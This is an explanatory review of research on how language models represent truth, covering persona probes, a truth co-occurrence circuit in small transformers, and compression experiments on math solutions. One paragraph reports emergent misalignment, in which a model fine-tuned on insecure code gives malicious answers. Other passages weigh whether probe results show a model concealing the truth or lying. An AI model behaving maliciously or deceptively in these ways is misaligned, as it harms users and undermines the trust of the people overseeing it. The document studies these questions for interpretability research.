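This is better evidence for personas than the probe results. Only A, B and C use the fourth operator in training, and two of them are truthful, so a model that followed the majority would have given the true answer for D as well. The model also could not have memorized what D does with that operator, because the training data contained no examples of it, so it must have used D's resemblance to C.

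But the model extended C's false rule to D just as it extended the true rule to G. This shows that the model groups agents who agree with each other and predicts that they will keep agreeing. If A and B had shared a set of false beliefs, the model would presumably have extended those to G. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge a related assumption, that their truthful agents agree on most or all operators, which truthful sources in the real world don't always do.

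They also looked for the answers in the model's activations. They trained two linear probes on the last layer, one to predict the true answer and one to predict the false answer. Each probe predicted only the first digit at which the two answers differ. They also trained control probes to predict the answer for an unrelated operator. If the activations contained only x and y, and the probes computed the answers from them, the control probes should have been about as accurate.

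| Agent | Truthful in training on | True answer (control) | False answer (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 of 3 operators | 92.7% (47.8%) | 96.4% (24.6%) |
| E | 1 of 3 | 91.9% (45.4%) | 94.7% (25.0%) |
| F | 2 of 3 | 97.8% (45.3%) | 90.8% (25.0%) |
| G | 3 of 3 | 100% (46.3%) | 79.3% (23.9%) |

Joshi and colleagues infer that the model computes both answers and then picks one to suit the persona. They call these experiments preliminary, and they did not test whether altering the activations would make the model switch answers.

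The rows for D and G are both what we would expect of a model that has learned two rules for each operator and when to use each. In the row for D, the model outputs a falsehood while the true answer is present in its activations, which looks like evidence of concealment. But the false answer is also present when the model outputs the truth, as the row for G shows. These results don't show that the model believes one rule rather than the other, and the experimenters could use probes to tell the rules apart only because they had supplied the labels.

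### The same idea in a pretrained model

Joshi and colleagues ran parallel experiments on Alpaca, a 2023 model that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Alpaca's scores are now of historical interest, but the design of the experiments is still relevant. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions.

A linear probe on Alpaca's activations could predict, from the question alone, whether the answer would be truthful. Its F1 score peaked at about 65% in layer 17. The probe did no better than guessing on the instructions before the question, and improved as it received more of the question. Its score reached 80% for history questions but never exceeded 55% for questions about stereotypes.

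They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 164. The training and test questions concerned unrelated facts, so learning that blood type has no effect on personality could not help with a question about the climate. They fine-tuned a second version on false answers, and two control versions on ordinary questions and answers from TriviaQA and MS MARCO. An automatic judge and the researchers scored the replies. The researchers also tried 83 questions about misconceptions from another benchmark, BIG-bench.

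| Fine-tuning data | Truthful on TruthfulQA (automatic judge) | Truthful on TruthfulQA (human judges) | Truthful on BIG-bench (human judges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

The large rise from 39% to 74% and the large fall to 10% are hard to explain by new knowledge. Fine-tuning on a fifth of the questions produced about the same improvement, as one would expect if fine-tuning mostly selected a persona that the model already had. The improvement also persisted when the fine-tuning left out a whole category of questions, such as misconceptions.

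The case is weaker outside TruthfulQA. On BIG-bench, training on true answers raised the score by about five points, or roughly four questions, which is well within the margin of error. One possible reason, which Joshi and colleagues mention, is that many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer. A model could learn to answer "no" more often without becoming more truthful in general. The drop on BIG-bench after training on false answers is harder to dismiss.

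The control results are also less consistent than Joshi and colleagues suggest. They describe the models trained on TriviaQA and MS MARCO as about as truthful as the original, but training on TriviaQA lowered the automatic score from 39% to 24% and halved the human one. Correct trivia answers evidently did not bring out a truthful persona. This fits their prediction that only questions with common misconceptions would do so, since trivia questions don't require a model to choose between the truth and a popular error, but it doesn't explain why the model got worse.

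Narrow fine-tuning can change much more than truthfulness, as later researchers found when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) traced the effect to directions in activation space that correspond to personas, above all a toxic one. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore the model's normal behaviour.

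If the persona hypothesis is right, such personas should come from the original training text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the likely sources and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on those documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning them on artificial instructions and responses based on the same content did. The stories may have supplied the persona without being enough to bring it out in an assistant's replies.

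### Who is speaking, or what is true

Joshi and colleagues don't claim that their models have learned what truth is. They write that their experiments show only that there are features a model can use to group truthful agents. Without knowing what those features are and whether they are spurious, it is hard to say that a model has robustly learned the concept of truth. A model that relied on formal tone, for example, would separate Wikipedia from a gossip forum but would also treat a well-written hoax as reliable. They add that, if their hypothesis is right, a model could not generalize truthfully to contexts for which its training text contained no true statements.

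They also point out that the speaker is unusually easy to identify in their arithmetic data, because each agent has its own token. A model trained on web text would have to infer the source from style and content. They mention that a model might also learn truthfulness from readers' comments that mark some forum posts as right or wrong. They consider this compatible with their hypothesis, since a model could use the comments to group the posts. The definition of a persona is broad enough to cover almost any feature that correlates with truth, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

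With this corpus, an experimenter could test whether a probe detects truth or the speaker by giving the model complete equations and applying the probe after the answer. In the worked example, 109 is false whether A or C writes it, so a probe that detects truth should reject it in both cases. A probe that detects the speaker would accept everything from A. A probe that detects whether an answer is typical of its author would reject 109 from A but accept it from C.

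Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned pretrained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name was Bob. For addition problems, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. Given "23 + 41 = 74", the model should answer "False" for Alice and "True" for Bob.

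The probes were trained only on prompts with Alice, so they could not succeed by detecting who was speaking. They could still have learned either whether the sum was correct or what the model was about to answer, because these are the same for Alice. Prompts with Bob can distinguish the two, because there the model's answer differs from the correct one. On these prompts, probes in the middle layers usually still indicated the correct answer even though the model's output was wrong. Probes in later layers were less predictable.

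Mallen and colleagues summarize this with the share of a performance gap that a probe recovers:

PGR = (AUROC − AUROC_floor) / (AUROC_ceiling − AUROC_floor)

AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to give Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained to give the true answers on Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling, and 75% when the probe was trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones.

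So in these models, a probe could follow the truth when the speaker changed. However, probes trained on Bob's answers also stopped following the model's output when Mallen and colleagues applied them to Alice's prompts, which resembles how the arithmetic model stored two answers side by side. All of these models had also been pretrained on large natural corpora, where correct sums are presumably far more common than Bob's, before they were trained on either character. They may therefore have had a representation of correct addition that training from scratch on evenly divided sources would not encourage.

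Other researchers now consider the speaker itself worth detecting. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) builds on the persona hypothesis and examines whether probes aimed at personas generalize better to new situations. The same problem arises when larger models role-play. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) concerns what happens to a model's representation of truth when it takes on a character, and von Klinski and colleagues found that their lie detector scored lowest on fictional characters in all three models they tested. Ravfogel and colleagues instead removed the speaker's name from the training text, so that a model could judge a source's reliability only by comparing the source's statements with facts the model had already learned.

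## A one-layer transformer that learns to mark false statements

Checking a text against learned facts helps a model predict the rest of the text only if errors cluster. Ravfogel and colleagues assume they do. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For instance, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. This hypothesis needs only a single property, reliability, whereas the persona hypothesis involves whole clusters of features.

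They looked for clustering in MAVEN-FACT, a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators recorded whether each event mentioned had happened. The annotators marked 2.09% of the 71,274 mentions with a definite label as certainly false. Two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as they would have if the labels were independent. But a "false" event here is one that the article presents as not having happened, as when it reports that a company did not sign a deal. An accurate article can contain many such denials, so their clustering doesn't establish that errors cluster.

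### Why it pays to infer a hidden bit

Ravfogel and colleagues generated sequences of only four tokens, x, y, x′, y′, to study the hypothesis without the complications of natural text. The tokens x and x′ are subjects, and y and y′ are the attributes the text gives them. Suppose the subjects are people, the attributes are birthplaces, and Anya Briar Forger's world also contains Carl, who was born in Denver.

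For each sequence, the program draws a hidden bit T, which is 1 with probability ρ and 0 otherwise. If T = 1, both attributes are correct:

Anya, Princeton, Carl, Denver

If T = 0, the program draws both attributes at random, with every city equally likely. The result might be:

Anya, Chicago, Carl, Boston

T never appears in the text. When the model predicts Carl's city, its only evidence about T is the city that came after Anya's name, and the model can use it only if it has learned where she was born. Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic model had an easier task, because a token at the start of each line named the agent.

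The benefit of knowing T can be calculated exactly. Let n be the number of cities. A model that has memorized the birthplaces but ignores T should give Denver the probability

a = ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

and every other city the probability b = (1 − ρ)/n. Its average loss on Carl's city is then

L_without = −a log a − (n − 1) b log b

A model that knows T has no loss when T = 1, because it can predict Denver with certainty. When T = 0, it can do no better than spread its probability evenly, for a loss of log n. Its average loss is

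L_with = (1 − ρ) log n

If n is large, a is close to ρ, and (n − 1)b is close to 1 − ρ. Since −log b = log n − log(1 − ρ), the loss without T comes close to −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ) log n. Subtracting L_with removes the last term and leaves

H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This is the binary entropy of ρ, the uncertainty in the toss of a coin that lands heads with probability ρ. With base-2 logarithms, knowing T lowers the loss by 1 bit per sequence at ρ = 0.5, by 0.72 bits at ρ = 0.8, and by only 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99. A model therefore loses little by treating all text as true when nearly all of it is.

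In practice the model has to infer T. With ρ = 0.8 and 20 cities, Princeton follows Anya in 81% of the sequences that begin with her: 80% because T = 1, and 1% because a random draw happened to pick the right city. By Bayes' rule,

P(T = 1 | Princeton) = 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20/20) = 0.988

Any other city can only have come from a random draw, so the probability that T = 1 drops to zero, and this changes the best prediction for Carl.

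| City given for Anya | Probability that T = 1 | Best probability for Denver |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Princeton (correct) | 0.988 | 0.988 |
| Any other city (wrong) | 0 | 0.05 |

With only 20 cities, the saving is less than 0.72 bits because random draws are sometimes right. A model given T would save 0.64 bits, and one that has to infer T from Anya's city saves 0.57.

So ordinary training on next-token prediction rewards a model for checking statements against its memory, even if nobody labels sentences as true or false. But the calculation doesn't show that a transformer will learn to do this, or that a linear probe could detect it if it did.

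### How a match cancels

Ravfogel and colleagues first examined a model simple enough to interpret directly. Its training data has 20 subjects and 20 attributes, and each attribute belongs to exactly one subject, so in this version no two people share a birthplace. The activations at each token are 83 numbers with fixed meanings. Forty record which tokens have appeared so far, three record the position in the sequence, and forty hold the scores of the possible next tokens. Attention is fixed to average the contributions of all the tokens so far at each position. Training adjusts only a matrix W, which determines what each token contributes.

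After training with ρ = 0.8, W had a clear structure. Leaving aside the position terms, a subject x and an attribute y contribute

W(x) = −α₁ · entry[x] + β₁ · score[g(x)]

W(y) = α₂ · entry[g⁻¹(y)] − β₂ · score[y]

Here entry[x] is the number that records the presence of x, score[y] is the score of y as the next token, and g⁻¹(y) is the subject that y belongs to. The strengths α₁, α₂, β₁ and β₂ are all positive, so the token for Anya lowers Anya's entry and raises Princeton's score. The token for Princeton raises Anya's entry and lowers Princeton's score.

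If the sequence starts with Anya and Princeton, these contributions cancel, completely if α₁ = α₂ and β₁ = β₂. If it starts with Anya and Chicago, and Chicago is the birthplace of someone called Bo, the sum is

−α₁ · entry[Anya] + α₂ · entry[Bo] + β₁ · score[Princeton] − β₂ · score[Chicago]

These are four different numbers, so none of them cancel. A vector's squared length is the sum of the squares of its numbers, and here it is larger than in the matching case by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂. A false statement therefore produces a longer vector than a true one.

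The model then normalizes the vector by dividing it by its length. Transformers generally use normalization to keep activations at a steady scale, and here it turns a difference in length into a difference in confidence. For example, if all four strengths are 3 and we ignore the position terms in W, each contribution has size 3/3 = 1 when the model reaches Carl, because it averages over three tokens.

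After "Anya, Princeton, Carl", the only nonzero numbers in the vector are the position marker and Denver's score. Both are 1, so the vector's length is √2. After "Anya, Chicago, Carl", those two numbers are still 1, but the four that failed to cancel also have size 1, so the length is √6. Dividing by the length gives Denver a score of 0.71 in the true case and 0.41 in the false case. The model then multiplies the scores by √83, about 9.1, and converts them into probabilities. Denver gets 94% after the true statement and 35% after the false one. Princeton, whose score Anya's token had raised, also gets 35% after the false statement.

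The tie with Princeton is a general feature of this construction. In Theorem 1, Ravfogel and colleagues assume that W has the structure above, with positive strengths and suitable position terms, and that the sequence names two different people. They prove that after a true statement, the second person's correct attribute scores higher than every other attribute by a definite margin. After a false statement the margin is zero, because the first person's stored attribute has the same score. The tie makes the prediction much less confident, which lowers the loss, although the ideal response would give all 20 cities equal probability.

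Theorem 2 concerns linear probes at the first attribute, the token for Princeton or Chicago. If W has the same structure, no linear probe can separate true statements from false ones before normalization, whatever the strengths. After normalization, a linear probe can separate them if 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂ is not zero, which holds whenever the strengths are positive.

A short proof shows that a linear probe can't separate all the true statements from the false ones before normalization. Swapping the cities in two true statements, "Anya, Princeton" and "Bo, Chicago", gives two false ones. Before normalization, each token contributes the same numbers whichever token it appears with, so the vectors of the two true statements have the same sum as those of the two false statements. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a vector's entries, so its outputs for the true pair must add up to the same total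 as its outputs for the false pair. It therefore can't put both true statements above a threshold and both false ones below it.

Normalization removes this obstacle because it divides each vector by its own length. The position marker is 1 in every vector before normalization and 1 divided by the length afterwards. In the example with Carl, it becomes 0.71 after a true statement and 0.41 after a false one, so a probe could separate the two using only this number.

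A third theorem explains why training produces this structure, for a version of the model without position terms. Two training steps on predicting Anya's city, followed by one on predicting Carl's, are enough to produce it in W, apart from terms that become negligible as the number of subjects grows. In the first step, the model learns to associate Anya with Princeton. In the second, it learns to subtract Anya's own entry, because normalization means that shrinking everything else raises Princeton's share of the vector. In the third, what remains of Anya's contribution interferes with predicting Carl's city, so the model learns to use the token for Princeton to remove it.

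On this account, the model learns to cancel what true pairs leave behind, and false pairs stand out because the cancellation fails for them. The theorem holds even at ρ = 1, when the training text contains no false statements. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments with fixed attention, a model trained only on true sequences still separated true from false, and was less confident after false ones.

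### Memorization first, truth later

In their main experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues trained every part of the model from scratch, because a result obtained with fixed attention and hand-chosen coordinates might not hold in a model that learns both. The model still had one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward layers, but it now represented each token with 256 numbers and had 512 subjects and 512 attributes to learn. They set ρ to 0.99 and trained for 50,000 batches of 128 sequences each, which takes no more than half an hour on an old graphics card. Throughout training, they fitted linear probes to predict whether a sequence was true.

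Within about 1,000 batches, the model memorized the facts. It predicted the right attribute in over 99% of true sequences, and it was just as confident in false ones. After "Anya, Chicago, Carl" it would still have given Denver a probability close to 1.

For thousands of batches after that, the probes found little. Around batch 7,500, a linear encoding of truth emerged abruptly, and at roughly the same time the model began to lower the probability of the memorized attribute in false sequences. By then it had trained on about 960,000 sequences, of which only about 9,600 were false. It makes sense that memorization came first, because the model can't detect a conflict between Chicago and Princeton until it has memorized Princeton.

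The trained model appears to work on the same principle as the simple one. At the second subject, its attention head roughly averaged the subject and attribute that came before. Probes did no better than guessing until after normalization. Along the main direction of variation in the learned embeddings, subjects and their attributes had opposite signs, so matching pairs tended to cancel. But when the embeddings were free to change, they took over part of the memorization. The neat pattern in the weights then partly disappeared and varied a good deal between runs.

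Separation was good but imperfect, as shown by the probes' final AUROC at the second subject.

| Facts to memorize | 32 numbers per token | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 2,048 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 4,096 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In the narrowest models, the probes did no better than chance. In the others, they did worse as the number of facts grew. Probes at the first attribute never exceeded 0.62 in these one-layer models, although the false statement is already complete at that point. The information isn't useful until the model must predict the second attribute, and one-layer models mostly computed it there. Four of five three-layer models instead computed it at the first attribute and copied it forward. An experimenter who probed only one position could easily conclude that a model does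 not represent truth when it actually represents it one token later.

Ravfogel and colleagues also varied ρ from 0.5 to 1. The encoding emerged later at higher values. This fits the entropy calculation, in which the saving falls from 1 bit at 0.5 to about 0.01 bits at 0.999. The encoding still emerged at 0.999, when one sequence in a thousand was false. They have no theory that predicts the exact timing.

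At ρ = 1 the encoding never emerged, though it had in the simple model. Unlike the simple model, this one could learn where to attend. If every sequence is true, Anya and Princeton don't help predict Carl's city, and averaging over them only adds noise. The model quickly learned to attend to Carl's token alone, so no information about the earlier statement reached the position where it predicted the city. Ravfogel and colleagues support this explanation with a calculation showing that the first training step on the attention weights already pushes them towards the current token. They note that this doesn't explain why the encoding still emerges when ρ is below 1.

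A corpus with no errors may therefore produce a model that can't recognize one. A model that can learn its own attention seems to need a few false statements in its training text, grouped together.

The experiment also bears on how to interpret a false output. Late in training, if the text has just misstated Anya's birthplace, the model assigns much of its probability to wrong cities for Carl, even though it has stored the correct answer, "Denver", and gives it after a true statement. Its activations also contain information that separates the two situations. A person who behaved this way might be lying, but the model is only predicting that a text that is wrong about Anya will also be wrong about Carl, as is true in its training corpus.

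### The same experiment with English sentences

The four-token sequences have little in common with natural language, so Ravfogel and colleagues ran a more realistic test with CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements, such as where a person was born or which language they speak. They made false versions by replacing the attribute with another of the same kind, then joined the statements in pairs. The statements in each pair were either both true or both false, and 99% of the pairs were true.

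They trained small transformers from scratch on these pairs, one relation at a time. Each layer had two attention heads and, as in ordinary language models, a feed-forward network. Most of the models had between two and nine layers. Across relations, model sizes and random starting points, the models again memorized the facts quickly, then developed a linear encoding of truth and became less certain after false statements. By the end of training, probes on the last layer separated true from false almost perfectly. Memorization took about the same time in every run, but the drop in confidence came sooner in some than in others. In a one-layer model, the probes improved, got worse and then improved again.

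These results show that the effect doesn't depend on simplified sequences or on a network without feed-forward layers. They provide little evidence about whether natural text would produce it, because the researchers arranged the statements so that the two were always both true or both false. The researchers' own figures show a much weaker association in news articles.

### Llama 3 8B

To see whether a model trained on natural text behaves as the hypothesis predicts, Ravfogel and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, a pretrained model that Meta released in 2024. They had it complete CounterFact statements about the language a person speaks, after other statements of the same kind that were either all true or all false. Two false statements reduced the probability of the correct language 4.55-fold compared with two true ones. (The difference in loss was 1.52, and e^1.52 is about 4.6.)

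The hypothesis predicts this drop, but so would other explanations. Language models tend to continue whatever pattern a prompt sets up, including a run of wrong answers. A model might have learned this habit from all kinds of repetitive text, without learning that false statements cluster.

Linear probes separated true from false statements about languages with over 95% accuracy in every middle and late layer. Training probably produced this separation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) ran a similar test on the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, and probes reached a perfect AUROC on the trained model but only 0.50 to 0.58 on the same model with random weights.

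A probe may still be detecting something narrower than truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the direction that dominates in early layers separates true from false correctly for affirmative sentences but reverses them for negated ones. A direction that works for both dominates only from the middle layers. All the CounterFact statements are affirmative, so testing a probe on them cannot show which of the two directions it uses.

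Ravfogel and colleagues also tested whether changing the activations would change the output. They took the difference between the average layer-11 activations for true and false statements, and added three times this difference to the activations at every token. The probability of the correct language tended to rise, even after false statements, so the intervention partly undid the effect of the misleading context. This is better evidence than a probe alone that the direction affects the model's predictions. Equally large shifts in random directions would make a useful comparison. It is also unclear whether the shift changed how the model treated the context or simply favoured the right answer.

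Other work suggests that context does affect how a model represents truth. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured the direction that separates true from false completions in four pretrained models, with and without a passage of context. The direction turned further when the passage contradicted what the model had learned than when it agreed with it.

The two phases are harder to find in a large model. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has published versions of its Pythia-6.9B model from many points in its training. Ravfogel and colleagues gave these versions groups of four CounterFact statements. They recorded how often each version completed the last statement correctly and how accurately a probe classified the earlier ones as true or false.

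| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

Here the two measures rose together, with no long period in which the model had memorized the facts but the probe found nothing. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because a model trained on web text keeps encountering new facts, so it is always memorizing some while learning to check others. The gap in the model's uncertainty between false and true contexts kept growing after memorization had slowed, which resembles the later phase in the small models.

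In Pythia, the separation built up gradually over many layers, and normalization did not create it as it had in the one-layer model. Ravfogel and colleagues present their circuit as one way a truth encoding can arise, and they expect large models to have others.

A pretrained model also doesn't necessarily get steadily better at telling true from false as training goes on. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples whose truth or falsehood was obvious, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", and then tested them on surprising truths (a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year) and common misconceptions. During training, models switched back and forth between following what was true and what merely sounded true.

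### What counts as true in these models

In the four-token world, the program defines g(x) as the correct attribute, but the model has no access to the program. It can learn only that Princeton follows Anya far more often than any other city does. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore treat truth in their model as the attribute that usually accompanies a subject. If most of the training text paired Anya with Chicago, the mechanism would mark "Princeton" as the error.

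This makes the signal a poor guide to the facts wherever a false belief is common, but it may be more useful for studying lying. The model compares a statement with what it has stored, so the signal is closer to a test of whether the statement contradicts the model's beliefs than of whether it contradicts the world. The signal would then not flag an honest mistake that the model had memorized, and a lie detector shouldn't flag one either. This is an inference from the mechanism, since none of these experiments trained a model on text that was mostly wrong about a fact. The model also judged only statements in the text it was reading, not assertions that it made to someone for a purpose.

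Each model also learned only one relation. Real subjects have many attributes, so a model must retrieve Anya's birthplace in one sentence and her employer in another. The experiments do not show whether a model trained on several relations would develop one truth direction for all of them or a separate direction for each.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found both general and specialized directions in pretrained models. Some directions separated true from false across very different kinds of statement, including definitions, scientific facts and facts about fictional worlds, while others worked for only one kind. They then steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions. Most of the specialized directions made it favour correct answers slightly more, and the general direction made it favour them slightly less. The general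 direction might therefore detect false statements without much influencing the model's output. The steering result for languages doesn't conflict with this, because it used a direction derived from the same relation it was tested on.

The uniform errors also make the task easier. When T = 0, each of the 511 wrong attributes is equally likely, so no single falsehood appears often enough to compete with the truth. Errors in real text are much less evenly spread. People who are wrong about Australia's capital mostly say Sydney, so a model could memorize Sydney as a second answer, and a text that gave it would not look like random noise. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) argues that a model has no basis for preferring the true rule over a false one if the errors all follow that false rule consistently and it is about as simple as the true one.

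## Mathematical problems with one correct and one false solution

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appear twice, once with a correct solution and once with a false one. Nothing else in the text indicates which solution is correct. Unlike Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic, the text does not label solutions with their authors. It also lacks the neighbouring statements that let Ravfogel and colleagues' models infer whether the rest of a sequence was true. If a model still favours the correct solutions, the reason must lie in the solutions themselves.

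In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, Krestnikov reported that models strongly favour truth over random errors and attributed this to truth being easier to compress. He later found that much of the effect came from how he had measured it. In the latest version, he uses a stricter measure and withdraws three of the original claims.

### Random errors and coherent errors

The program writes problems in arithmetic, factorization, equation solving and differentiation, along with step-by-step solutions, which it checks with algebra software. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution is to expand the bracket to get 6x + 15, then subtract 4x to get 2x + 15.

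To create a random error, the program replaces one step with a plausible slip, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. The slip varies from one problem to the next and cannot be predicted from the problem itself.

To make a coherent error, the program applies the same false rule to every problem of a given type. One such rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, which leaves the second term unmultiplied. It turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5, and the final answer becomes 2x + 5.

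Each of the main corpora contains 5,000 problems. Krestnikov trained GPT-2-type models with 3.5, 12, 26 and 86 million parameters on them, using four random starting points for each size. He tested these models on the problems they had trained on, because those were the only problems for which he knew exactly how often each answer had appeared. Later models had up to 3.08 billion parameters and used related corpora in which not every problem has both a correct and a false solution.

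His original measure was pair accuracy, the share of problems on which a model had a lower loss on the correct solution than on one false solution. The four model sizes scored between 72% and 89% when the errors were random and close to 50% when they were coherent. It looked as though models could reliably distinguish correct solutions from those with random errors, but not from those with coherent errors.

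### Why one false answer is not enough

Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are correct and that the other half each contain one of 12 equally common errors. If its probabilities match these frequencies, it gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each false one about 4.2%. When the correct solution is paired with one false solution, it has 50/(50 + 4.2), or 92%, of their combined probability. The correct solution is more probable in every such pair, so pair accuracy would be 100%, even though the model gives the false solutions a total probability of 50%.

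If the false answer can take n equally likely forms, the correct answer's share in such a comparison is n/(n + 1), which approaches 100% as n grows. A score far above 50% may therefore show only that the errors take many forms.

Krestnikov's remedy was to add up all the false forms. For a problem x with correct solution c, let F(x) be the set of every false solution that the program could have written. The aggregate share is

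share = P(c | x) / [P(c | x) + Σ P(f | x)], summed over all f in F(x)

Each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a false one, so a model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many forms the errors take. This is the measure's null value, the score expected from a model with no preference for either solution. Computing the measure requires a complete list of possible errors, which Krestnikov could make because he wrote the program that generated them. A script checks that every error in the corpus is on the list and stops if one is missing.

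| Parameters | Pair accuracy, random errors | Aggregate share, random errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% |

Only the largest of these models favours the correct solutions, and its margin is nine points, compared with the 37 that pair accuracy suggests. When the errors were coherent, the correct solution's share was between 43.5% and 48.8%. Each problem has only one false form in that case, so the number of forms cannot distort the comparison.

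A second, much larger corpus contains about 200,000 problems, half with a correct solution and half with a false one. When the false solutions contained random errors, the correct solution's share of the probability rose from 50.2% in the smallest model to 57.6%, 59.0% and 59.4% in the larger ones. The results for the two corpora are close at 86 million parameters but differ at 12 and 26 million, where the models favour correct solutions only with the second corpus. Pair accuracy is misleading, most clearly for the smallest model, which scored 76.3% on that measure while dividing its probability almost evenly between correct and false solutions.

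### Length and leakage

The false solutions were 0.58 characters shorter on average than the correct ones. In the worked example, 2x + 5 is one character shorter than 2x + 15. These models read text one character at a time, and the probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its characters, so each extra character lowers it. This could explain at least part of the slight preference for coherent errors over the truth that shares of 43.5% to 48.8% seem to show. The first version of the paper did not account for length and argued from such scores that models follow whichever rule is simpler.

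When Krestnikov kept only problems whose two solutions had the same length, the share rose to between 46.7% and 49.3%, and to between 49.3% and 49.9% in the second corpus. Length therefore explains most, and perhaps all, of the apparent preference for falsehood.

The very low shares of the smallest models have a different cause. A share of 18.6% would mean that a model puts more than four-fifths of the probability on false solutions, although half of its training solutions were correct. To test whether this was a real preference, Krestnikov trained models on problems with no false solutions at all and scored them against a list of 18 possible errors. Ideally they would all score 100%, but they averaged 64.1%, 93.2%, 97.3% and 99.7%, from the smallest model to the largest.

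The smallest model cannot do the mathematics reliably, so it assigns some probability to nearly correct answers, many of which are on the list of errors. This can only lower the share, so it can't explain the 59.0% at 86 million parameters, but it could hide a small preference for truth in the smaller models. A share below 50% may likewise reflect only a model's uncertainty about the right answer.

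Krestnikov also had the models write out solutions, taking the most likely character at each step. At every size, models trained on random errors solved more problems than models trained on coherent errors. At 86 million parameters, the figures were 52.8% and 35.5%. Neither group solved any multi-step arithmetic problems.

This test does not score any false solution, but scattered errors can still affect its result. If a model outputs its most probable answer and divides the false probability evenly among 12 forms, it answers correctly whenever the correct answer's probability exceeds 1/13, or about 8%, even if most of its probability is on false answers.

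The same arithmetic applies to other experiments with noisy data. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) trained small transformers to add long numbers and found that they remained accurate when up to 80% of the training answers were random. Biased errors, which the models had generated themselves in earlier rounds, did more harm than random errors at a similar rate, which fits Krestnikov's contrast between coherent and random errors. But when random errors are spread over billions of possible sums, a correct answer that appears 20% of the time can easily be the most common one, so the models can be accurate without any preference for the truth.

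### The compression explanation

Why should training favour truth over random errors at all? Krestnikov's first answer was compression. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for text to which a model gives probability p, so a model with a lower loss can store the same text in fewer bits. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning the structure of a dataset as equivalent to compressing it. The minimum description length principle turns this idea into a way of choosing between models. It selects the model M that minimizes

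L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and L(D | M) is the number needed to describe the data D with the model's help. The correct rules of algebra take few bits and cover thousands of solutions. Random slips have no common rule, so each needs its own entry. A single false rule is about as short as the true one, which would explain why coherent errors do equally well.

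The theory also applies to cases in between, where the false solutions come from N different rules and the program picks one at random for each problem. The rules are short, but the model also has to store which one was used for each problem. This takes log₂ N bits per problem, or 1 bit for two rules and 3.3 bits for ten. The theory therefore predicts that the model will favor correct solutions more as N grows.

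When Krestnikov trained 3.5-million-parameter models on such corpora, pair accuracy rose as the theory predicted. The first version of the paper presented this as its most revealing result, but the aggregate share, computed later for the same models, did not rise.

| False rules | Pair accuracy | Aggregate share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 77.6% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 84.8% | 41.9% |
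| 10 | 88.3% | 38.7% |

The jump between one rule and two occurs because a model that can't predict which of the two rules the program will use gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each false answer 25%. The correct answer is then more likely than either false answer, although the two false answers together are as likely as the correct one.

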